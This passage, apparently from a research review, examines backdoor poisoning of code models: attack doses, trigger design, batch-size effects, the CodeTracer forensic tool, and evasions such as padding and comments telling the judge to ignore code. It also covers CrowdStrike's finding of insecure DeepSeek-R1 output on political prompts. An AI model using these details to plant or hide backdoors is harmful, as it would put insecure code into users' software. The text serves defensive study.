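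If the same number held for code, 250 files would be about one in two million of the files in those 32 languages. A random sample of 100,000 files would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of the 250. The attacker could put all 250 in a single repository. StarCoder2's developers trained on their data between four and five times, so the model would be trained on each planted file more than once, which might lower the number an attacker needs.

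It is unknown whether this finding holds for code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, without first fine-tuning the model for a task. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that is the same whatever the prompt, whereas a model that suggests insecure code has to recognise a suitable place and write something that works there. They leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. Mada cites a 2025 study in which only about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough for a code model, so fine-tuning may well require fewer poisoned samples.

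Filtering could also matter more in practice than in the experiment, where the poison went straight into the training data. A filter for line length or quality could catch many documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but it would be much less likely to catch a tidy function with a weak security setting.

An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive later training. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they say that earlier research on the question is inconclusive. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, close to the largest StarCoder2 but far smaller than the biggest open models of 2026.

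## Tracing an insecure completion back to its training files: CodeTracer

If poisoned files get past every check on the corpus, the first sign may be a programmer's report that a coding assistant has suggested insecure code. CodeTracer, a tool from July 2026, starts from such a report and searches the training data for the files that caused the behaviour. In its developers' main tests, it missed at most 3% of the planted files. On average, it flagged about twice as many clean files as planted ones. These false positives do little harm when the list of flagged files is used to clean a corpus, but would be serious if someone used it to accuse people.

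### What the investigator has to work with

CodeTracer comes from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, the investigator has the fine-tuning corpus and a report of the insecure completion, containing the prompt and the model's code. The gradients, which would show how each training example changed the model's weights, no longer exist, and CodeTracer doesn't use the weights.

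Earlier work on forensic attribution, which means tracing an incident back to its cause, assumed the investigator had access to much more. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) gave the investigator the model, the training pipeline and all the training data. Its tool groups training examples by their effect on the weights, makes the model unlearn a group, and rules that group out if the attack doesn't depend on it. On image and malware classifiers, the tool had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 96.8%. It works with groups because a single poisoned example has little effect by itself. Influence functions, a standard way to estimate the effect of each example, had precision and recall below 69% on small images, and a run on a larger image collection hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

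Shan and colleagues' method tests whether a group of files caused the behaviour. CodeTracer instead looks for files that resemble the bad output. This takes much less computation, but resemblance doesn't prove that a file had any effect.

### The three stages

Suppose a programmer reports that an assistant completed a download function with this line:

```python
r = requests.get(url, verify=False)
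```

The last argument switches off the certificate check, so someone on the same network could impersonate the site. CodeTracer handles the report in three stages.

1. Summarise the behaviour. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, turns the report into a structured record called a fingerprint. It names the weakness, gives a standard form of the code without the original variable names, and explains why the code is dangerous. It also lists other ways to write the same thing and disguises that an attacker might use.
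2. Narrow the corpus. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions. The code model UniXcoder converts each function and the reported code into representations, and CodeTracer measures how similar they are. A file gets the score of its most similar function, and the 500 files with the highest scores become candidates.
3. Judge the candidates. GPT-4.1 compares each candidate with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer reports the files that get a "yes".

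Three kinds of file might reach the third stage in this example. The judge should answer "yes" for a planted file that disables the check under a disguised library name. It should also answer "yes" for a legitimate test script that disables the check for a server on the programmer's own machine, because the fingerprint describes the weakness, not who wrote the code or why. It should reject a function that downloads a file with the check left on, even though the function looks similar enough to become a candidate.

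CodeTracer needs all three stages. In tests on one weakness, it missed 31% to 51% of the planted files without the fingerprint, 40% to 95% when it searched by similarity of text instead of code, and 40% to 85% when a clustering algorithm replaced the judge.

### Results on three weaknesses

The developers planted 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones for most attacks. For TrojanPuzzle they planted 140, because that attack uses seven variants of each example. The three weaknesses were the same as in the CodeScan tests: cross-site scripting through unsafe web templates, disabled certificate checks, and servers open to every network. The clean code came from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars.

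The table shows the results for disabled certificate checks. The last column gives the attack success rate after the developers removed the traced files and retrained the model.

| Attack | Success before | Planted files missed | Clean files flagged | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues' attack | 89% | 1% | 26 | 3% |
| COVERT | 76% | 1% | 33 | 1% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 23% | 2% | 41 | 1% |
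| CodeBreaker, disguised against static analysis | 77% | 0% | 60 | 0% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against GPT-4 | 64% | 0% | 72 | 0% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against ChatGPT | 41% | 1% | 35 | 2% |
| BADCODE | 82% | 1% | 42 | 2% |
| CodePoisoner | 73% | 1% | 25 | 1% |

Results for the other two weaknesses were similar. The developers count ten attacks, apparently these eight plus two aimed at CodeTracer itself. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents on average.

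The CodeTracer team counts sixteen baselines: ten tracing methods, four detectors of poisoned code and two tools for locating ordinary software failures. The ten tracing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the planted files. Several were designed for different problems, such as finding the source of false information in a search-based chatbot, and Help Net Security notes that some were the CodeTracer team's own earlier work. Shan and colleagues' method missed 17% to 89% of the planted files. The team's explanation is that poisoned code doesn't form a cluster separate from clean code, which also fits the poor record of activation clustering on code.

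CodeTracer uses GPT-4.1 for two of its three stages, but its results probably don't depend on that model. It missed no more than 4% of the planted files with any of five replacements, including GPT-5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### A false positive rate that can't be high

CodeTracer's reported false positive rate is 0.00 for every attack. The rate is a share of all 80,000 clean files, but the judge examines only 500 candidates, so the rate would be only about 0.6% even if the judge answered "yes" to every one.

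In the tests with 20 planted files, CodeTracer flagged an average of 44 clean ones, so about 69% of the files it flagged were clean. If the search finds all 20 planted files, the judge receives 480 clean candidates and wrongly flags about 9% of them.

The test on a larger corpus is harder to interpret. With eight million clean examples instead of 80,000, CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the planted files. But in the smaller corpus, keeping 250 candidates instead of 500 raised the share it missed from at most 3% to between 5% and 9%, so some planted files must have ranked behind more than 200 clean ones. In a corpus a hundred times larger with the same mix of code, those files would rank behind more than 20,000 clean ones, far outside the top 500. CodeTracer may have still found them because the developers kept more candidates in this test, or because the extra files contained less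 relevant code.

### Planted files or merely similar ones

CodeTracer finds files that contain the reported weakness, including the planted ones. Help Net Security points out that all three weaknesses are common in honest code, though it gives no figures. It adds that a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include code with these weaknesses. The 25 to 72 clean files flagged in the certificate tests may be honest code that contains the weakness, or the judge may have flagged them by mistake. The developers count them all as errors.

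One of the developers' tests addresses the question but doesn't settle it. They planted files from four attacks at once and treated one attack as the cause of the reported completion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of that attack's files, and the developers conclude that it identified the true source. However, all four attacks teach the same template weakness, and the fingerprint should match that weakness however it is disguised, so the judge could have flagged the other three attacks' files too. If there were 60 of them, flagging them all would raise the false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, and it would still round to 0.00.

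A model may also produce an insecure completion without having been attacked. In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), researchers asked chatbots, without mentioning security, to write a simple file server, and 76 of the 80 answers let outsiders read files they shouldn't. Tracing one of those answers with CodeTracer would probably return files that nobody had poisoned. CodeTracer's three stages don't distinguish an attack from an insecure pattern that the model learned from ordinary code.

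As with static analysis, cleaning the corpus doesn't require this distinction. A developer loses almost nothing by removing 44 clean files out of 80,000, and if those files contain the weakness, the model is better off without them. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) argues that developers should exclude problematic code from training sets, or at least flag it as high risk, whatever its origin. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code quality, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to weaknesses in generated code.

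Shan and colleagues list high precision as a requirement for forensic tools because a false positive can lead to a false accusation. An investigator who blamed whoever wrote each file on CodeTracer's list would be wrong about two times in three. Provenance records could help narrow the list.

### When the investigator finds only some of the poison

CodeTracer's high recall matters because a backdoor can survive if a few poisoned files remain. In one template test, Shan and colleagues' method missed 17% of the planted files, three or four out of 20. After removal and retraining, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 65%. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) found the same problem in image classifiers. When 1% of the training data was bad, removing 80% of the bad examples and retraining from scratch did not undo the damage. One unlearning method,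 Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it significantly reduced accuracy and failed completely on a second kind of manipulation.

A search for visibly bad files could also miss poison that shows no sign of the behaviour it teaches. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They think the ordinary lists help the model link the behaviour to the name instead of to the task.

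A search of those files for German text would find nothing, and a reviewer who judged them one at a time would have no reason to remove any. It is an open question whether an attacker could teach a model a weak security setting this way.

### Attackers who know about CodeTracer

The developers tested two attacks on CodeTracer itself. One padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code so that the search would rank them lower, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the planted files. The other added comments telling the judge to ignore the code next to them, and CodeTracer missed 2%. The developers partly attribute these low miss rates to splitting files into functions, but splitting can't remove padding inside a malicious function. More likely, the padded functions still resembled the reported code more closely than most clean code did.

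CodeTracer also worked when the attacker split the insecure code across three functions that were each harmless on their own. It missed 2% of the planted files, while the ten other tracing methods missed 41% to 84%.

The developers acknowledge that someone who wanted a rival's code removed from a training set could report a fake completion resembling it, and CodeTracer would search for matches. They suggest that a person review reports first. If the investigator also has the model, running the reported prompt several times would be a simple check, although a model that samples its answers may not repeat a rare completion.

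### What tracing adds to filtering

A filter has to check every file for every kind of weakness, because the attacker's choice isn't yet known. CodeTracer starts from a report that identifies the weakness in a completion, so it is practical to have a large language model examine 500 files closely. In the template tests, the static analysis tool CodeQL missed 47% to 100% of the planted files, and a detector based on a language model missed 62% to 89%.

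Tracing can also catch poison added after the training data was filtered. Shan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into a server and changes the data. They add that identifying the responsible files can lead a company to the weak point in its data pipeline, and that the risk of identification may deter attackers, who need to be caught only once.

These benefits depend on somebody noticing the bad completion. Code with a weak security setting usually works, and programmers accept many suggestions after a quick glance, so a backdoor could go unreported for a long time. CodeTracer's tests cover only fine-tuning data. Repeating a fine-tuning run without the bad files is affordable, but repeating the pre-training of a large model may not be.

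The investigator also needs the corpus. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that someone inspecting an open-weight model may never have had it. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that needs only the weights, one reported failure and a small set of clean examples. The method measures how strongly each token of the reported prompt affects the probability of the bad answer, and treats the most influential group of tokens as the trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those tokens, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to what they were.

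Patcher targets backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests, where a refusal is always an acceptable answer. A coding assistant would instead have to learn a secure completion for each prompt. If the trigger were a coding style or the subject of the victim's file, there might also be no small group of tokens to single out.

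## Twenty poisoned examples among 454,451: how realistic the tests are

Most researchers who test attacks and defences on code models poison at least 1% of the training data. In the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a standard collection of about 500,000 functions with descriptions, 1% means 5,000 functions, which few attackers could slip in. Wang and colleagues therefore tried much smaller doses. They report that 20 poisoned functions among 454,451 are enough to plant a backdoor, and that a common defence can't remove even one of them. Their detailed results support only weaker versions of both claims. (Their study has gone by two titles, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* and *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*)

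### How the summariser study worked

The tests use 20 poisoned examples because half of the repositories in the Java data contribute at least 20 functions. An attacker who got one repository into the dataset, with a trigger in every function, would therefore have an even chance of planting at least 20 examples. The attacker could propose the changes to a popular project, or publish a new project and buy stars for it. Someone who redistributed an altered copy of the whole dataset could choose any poisoning rate, but Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because developers rarely use datasets from untrusted sources.

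They fine-tuned three small models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to summarise Java functions. Each poisoned function had a trigger and the same reassuring description that AFRAIDOOR's developers used. The trigger was a fixed line of dead code, dead code generated from a grammar, or a comment that a language model wrote to fit the function. Most tests used 10,000 training functions, ten passes through the data, and a batch size of 1, so the model's weights changed after every example.

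The tests measured attack success and how often clean functions accidentally triggered the backdoor. At poisoning rates below 1%, accidental triggering happened less than 0.2% of the time on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. An unpoisoned model would almost never write the attacker's exact sentence, so even a low attack success rate indicates a backdoor.

### Dose, trigger and batch size

Among 10,000 functions, a single poisoned one had no effect. Increasing the number of poisoned functions from three to nine raised the attack success rate from zero to more than 80% for almost every combination of model and trigger. This steep rise also helps the defender, because removing five or six of nine poisoned functions would probably disable the backdoor.

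Models learned fixed triggers most easily and the language model's comments least easily. Longer triggers also worked better. With five poisoned functions, CodeT5+ produced the target for an average of 2.4% of triggered inputs when the trigger had one to five extra tokens, and for 29.6% when it had six to ten.

Batch size had one of the largest effects. At 0.1% poisoning, average attack success fell from more than 80% with a batch size of 1 to less than 5% with a batch size of 32. A poisoned function in a batch of 32 shares its weight update with 31 others, most of them clean. But larger batches also mean fewer updates, about 313 per pass through the training data instead of 10,000. The models also did worse at their ordinary task, with PLBART's BLEU score falling from 18.3 to 2.7. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore be because the models learned less overall.

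Wang and colleagues used a default batch size of 1 because developers whose hardware has little memory often use small batches, and because it made the attack strongest. Their main results therefore come from conditions that favour the attacker.

Attack success also depended on when training stopped. With five poisoned functions and a fixed trigger, CodeT5+ produced the target output more than 90% of the time after four passes through the training data, but only about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model began to memorise the five functions instead of learning the trigger. They also suggest making the model's choice of words more random. This roughly halved attack success on CodeT5 for two of the triggers at this poisoning rate, but made almost no difference at rates of 0.5% or more.

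### What happened at 454,451

Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned functions at 20 and enlarged the training set. The table shows the attack success rate at the two largest sizes.

| Model | Trigger | 300,000 functions | 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5 | Grammatical | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5 | Written by a language model | Below 2% | 0% |
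| CodeT5+ | Fixed | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+ | Grammatical | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+ | Written by a language model | 49.3% | 0.02% |

PLBART never learned the backdoor from 20 poisoned functions in a training set of 100,000 or more. Poisoning 20 functions in 300,000 was a serious attack on two other models, but with 20 in 454,451 the backdoor worked on at most one triggered function in seven.

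The results are also erratic. The attack's success rate on CodeT5 with grammatical triggers was 10% at 250,000 functions and 51.8% at 300,000, although the larger set dilutes the poison more. With so few poisoned examples, the results may depend heavily on chance, both in which functions the attacker picks and in how training proceeds. Only repeated runs could measure this effect.

These figures complicate Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share hardly does. Share alone is clearly a poor guide, since at the same 0.01% poisoning rate, one poisoned function among 10,000 had no effect, while 20 among 200,000 planted a working backdoor. But with the number fixed at 20, using 50% more training data nearly eliminated the fixed-trigger backdoors. Twenty may be close to the minimum for these models, where dilution still matters. CodeTracer's developers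 also planted working backdoors with 20 examples, but among only 80,000.

### What deleting 30 functions can show

Wang and colleagues tested one defence, spectral signatures, which ranks training examples by how unusual their representations are. They ruled out activation clustering, ONION, OSeqL and CodePurify by argument, saying, for example, that OSeqL works only on classifiers. Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned functions in either of two test sets, one with 8 in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000. They did not report a test on the full set of 454,451.

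The tests used the usual rule of deleting 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker planted, which means 30 deletions for 20 poisoned functions. With a perfect ranking, those deletions would remove all 20 and ten clean functions. But if the poisoned functions ranked just below the most unusual 1% of clean functions, about 4,544 clean functions in the full dataset would rank above them, and all 30 deletions would be clean. Recall would be zero, although deleting about 1% of the data would have removed all the poison.

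The result shows only that spectral signatures ranked no poisoned function among the 30 most suspicious of 300,000, not how far down the list the poisoned functions were or whether a larger deletion would have caught them. The deletion rule also depends on the poisoning rate, which defenders don't know. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, another version of their re-examination, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) therefore delete a fixed share of the data. Their smaller share, 10%, would be about 45,000 of 454,451 functions. They cite the evidence that very low poisoning rates can work, but their own tests start at 1%.

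Wang and colleagues add that spectral signatures becomes impractical at 300,000 functions because its computing time grows with the square of the dataset's size. This limit probably comes from their implementation, since Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the technique on about 490,000 Java methods in 2020.

### The base rate

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when poison is this rare. Suppose a detector finds all 20 poisoned functions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 454,431. It flags about 4,564 functions in total, and fewer than 0.5% of them are poisoned. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates.

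| False positive rate | Clean functions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,443 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 4,544 | 0.44% |
| 0.1% | 454 | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 31% |

For half of its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 22,700 clean functions. KillBadCode's lowest false positive rate in its developers' tests was 0.5%, more than a hundred times that rate.

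Deleting all 4,564 functions would remove only 1% of the data, but reading them at one minute each would take about 76 hours. On the 528 million files used to train StarCoder2's largest model, the same detector would raise more than five million false alarms, too many to read by hand.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Tests of defences usually start from a deliberately poisoned model. In their 2026 study of natural backdoors, Chen and colleagues instead applied five defences to models with no planted poison, then tried triggers they had found earlier by searching undefended models. The table averages their results over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. For code search, it shows how far down the results list the triggered snippet appears, so a higher figure means a weaker trigger. The other columns show attack success rates.

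| Defence | Defect detection | Summarisation | Code repair | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 27.3% down |
| Activation clustering | 21.4% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 32.4% down |
| KillBadCode | 36.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 33.7% down |
| DeCE | 42.4% | 10.8% | 2.9% | 34.6% down |
| CodePurify | 16.4% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 36.1% down |
| Unlearning | 2.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 48.7% down |

The averages hide large differences between models. In defect detection, activation clustering cut the attack's success rate on UniXcoder from 68.1% to 28.7% but raised it on CodeT5 from 6.4% to 11.9%. DeCE raised it on CodeBERT from 37.7% to 47.1%.

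The mixed results make sense because three of these methods depend on traces of poisoning that can be weak or absent. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved a function's representation by an average distance of 7.82, compared with 2.82 for a natural trigger. Functions with natural triggers stayed mixed in with the clean ones, so clustering has no separate group to find. KillBadCode looks for tokens that stand out from ordinary code, but natural triggers come from ordinary code. DeCE slows the learning of improbable answers, and neither "vulnerable" nor "safe" is improbable.

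Unlearning did best, but the test favoured it. Chen and colleagues found the triggers with EliBadCode's search, which also supplies the triggers that the unlearning defence relies on. They reply that two other versions of the search also find effective triggers, which suggests that the weaknesses are real but doesn't show that unlearning removes triggers that a search misses. They concede that an attacker who found an overlooked trigger could exploit the repaired model almost as well as before. Such triggers are probably common, since a new search method that Chen and colleagues designed found much more varied ones than EliBadCode did. Unlearning also worsened code search, lowering the mean reciprocal rank by 0.025 to 0.046.

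Natural backdoors appear to come more from the data than from the training procedure. Chen and colleagues varied seven training settings for CodeBERT, such as batch size and learning rate, and the natural trigger's success rate stayed near 40%. Every trigger they examined in code search and summarisation contained at least one token that appeared unusually often with the target word. When they removed `filename` from one trigger, the promoted snippet moved from 31% to 41% of the way down the search results.

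A scanner that relied on success rates alone couldn't tell a weak planted backdoor from a natural trigger that arose by accident. On CodeT5, natural triggers changed the chosen word in 16% of summaries, while the best planted trigger in the full Java dataset worked 14.1% of the time. Checking the output would help, because the natural triggers changed one word, while the planted one produced a whole fixed sentence.

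Somewhat larger models were no safer. Natural triggers for summarisation worked 5.4% of the time on average on a one-billion-parameter StarCoder and 7.1% on a DeepSeek-Coder model of similar size, both within the range of 3% to 16% for the three smaller models. One trigger found in a small copy of GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12% of the time, but two others failed.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

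*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a similar pattern in a far larger model. CrowdStrike tested the open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the one sentence in its instructions that said whom the code was for.

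When the instructions included no such detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong.

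CrowdStrike sent each model 30,250 prompts, but only 250 for each of the 121 versions of the instructions (50 tasks, five times each). The two published rates therefore represent about 48 and 68 insecure answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of single comparisons. Across 120 altered versions, a couple would probably show such an increase by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation because the effect is concentrated on politically sensitive subjects, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates for individual subjects that readers would need to check this.

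The scoring adds more uncertainty because a language model judged how secure each answer was. CrowdStrike had a person check 85 answers, and the judge was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. The errors matter little if they fall equally on all the prompts, but they could matter a lot if a mention of Tibet in the code affected the judge's scores.

CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1 with two Western models but published only the Western models' baseline rates, so a commentary in Lawfare could only assume that other models had done better on the control-system prompt.

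None of this shows that anyone poisoned DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its best guess is that training the model to follow official Chinese positions also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes. The case differs from the planted backdoors in most tests because the trigger is a subject rather than a specific string, and the effect is a modest rise in many kinds of weakness. Scanners such as CodeScan and FreqRank, which look for one recurring output, would probably find nothing.

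### Assumptions that make defences look better

The table lists seven common assumptions in tests of defences, what each can hide, and work that relaxes it.

| Assumption | What it can hide | Work that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| The defender knows the poisoning rate | Deleting too few or far too many examples | Le and colleagues delete a fixed share, but test only 1% to 10% poisoning |
| The defender has clean reference data | A trigger in the reference data can make the method miss that trigger | Yuan and colleagues tested this on their own method |
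| Small, older models are representative | Larger models may represent triggers differently | Yan and colleagues scanned models with up to 34 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning stands in for pre-training | Whether the backdoor survives later training | Souly and colleagues poisoned pre-training, but the target was gibberish |
| The model has one backdoor | A repair may remove one and leave another | CodeTracer's developers planted files from four attacks at once |
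| One programming language is enough | Effects of a language's naming rules and habits | Chen and colleagues used C, Java and Python, mostly with one language per task |
| The attacker doesn't know the defence | The attacker can choose a trigger that the method handles badly | CodeTracer's developers tried two attacks on their own tool |

Other assumptions favour the attacker. Wang and colleagues put the poison straight into the training set, so it never had to pass a duplicate or quality filter. They also wrote the descriptions themselves, used the batch size that worked best for the attack and gave every poisoned function the same target sentence. A stricter test of the defence could also give the attack fewer advantages.

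Adaptive attackers are also at a disadvantage. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Someone who published poisoned files in 2024 couldn't have designed them to evade CodeTracer, which appeared in 2026. The defender has this advantage only if they keep the corpus and recheck it with newer tools.

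### Are newer studies correcting this?

Surveys have begun to drop the poisoning rate as the main measure. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attack's effectiveness depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not the rate. The survey bases this on the 250-document study, which didn't involve code. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that both the number and the rate matter for code models. The survey also cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of image links, for about $60. The attacker would change what the links lead to after someone has compiled the list, so the attack doesn't transfer directly to a corpus such as The Stack v3, which stores the files themselves.

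Some new experiments still set the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (October 2026), a paper about attacking with less poison, allows up to 1%. Its strongest attacker also has the victim's training data, while weaker ones may have only part of it. Yang and colleagues, who developed semantic consensus decoding, describe poisoning rates of 1% to 10% as realistic, although they note that defenders seldom know the rate. Their attacks on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 97% of the time at 10% poisoning but only 46% at 1%, so tests at 10% are a poor guide to results at 1%.

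Improta's 2025 dataset does not rely on a different assumption, that poison always comes with a trigger. It has 1,610 pairs of descriptions and Python code, and 375 of the descriptions have both a secure and an insecure version of the code. Anyone can use it to test whether a detector recognises insecure code with no other clue. But Improta's own tests kept several of the other assumptions by using small models, a single language and poisoning rates of 5% or more.

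A more realistic test would fix the number of planted files, for example at 20 or 250, and vary the size of the corpus. The defender would choose how much to delete without knowing how many files were planted, and the researchers would then retrain the model and measure the attack again. They would also run the defence on unpoisoned models, because natural backdoors would probably cause some false alarms.

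### Has anyone poisoned a real code model?

Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and CrowdStrike document no case in which an outsider's poisoned files put a backdoor in a code model in public use. DeepSeek-R1 is the closest case, but its cause is unknown. The malicious editor extension that Help Net Security described in October 2026 doesn't count, because it involved tampering with the software around a model. Souly and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate a complete attack.

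These researchers weren't surveying real incidents, so the fact that they report none is weak evidence that none have happened. An insecure suggestion looks like an ordinary mistake, and a developer who discovered poisoned code in a private corpus might not announce it. The evidence so far shows that small numbers of planted files can change small code models under favourable conditions, but not how often anyone has tried this on a commercial assistant or whether it worked.
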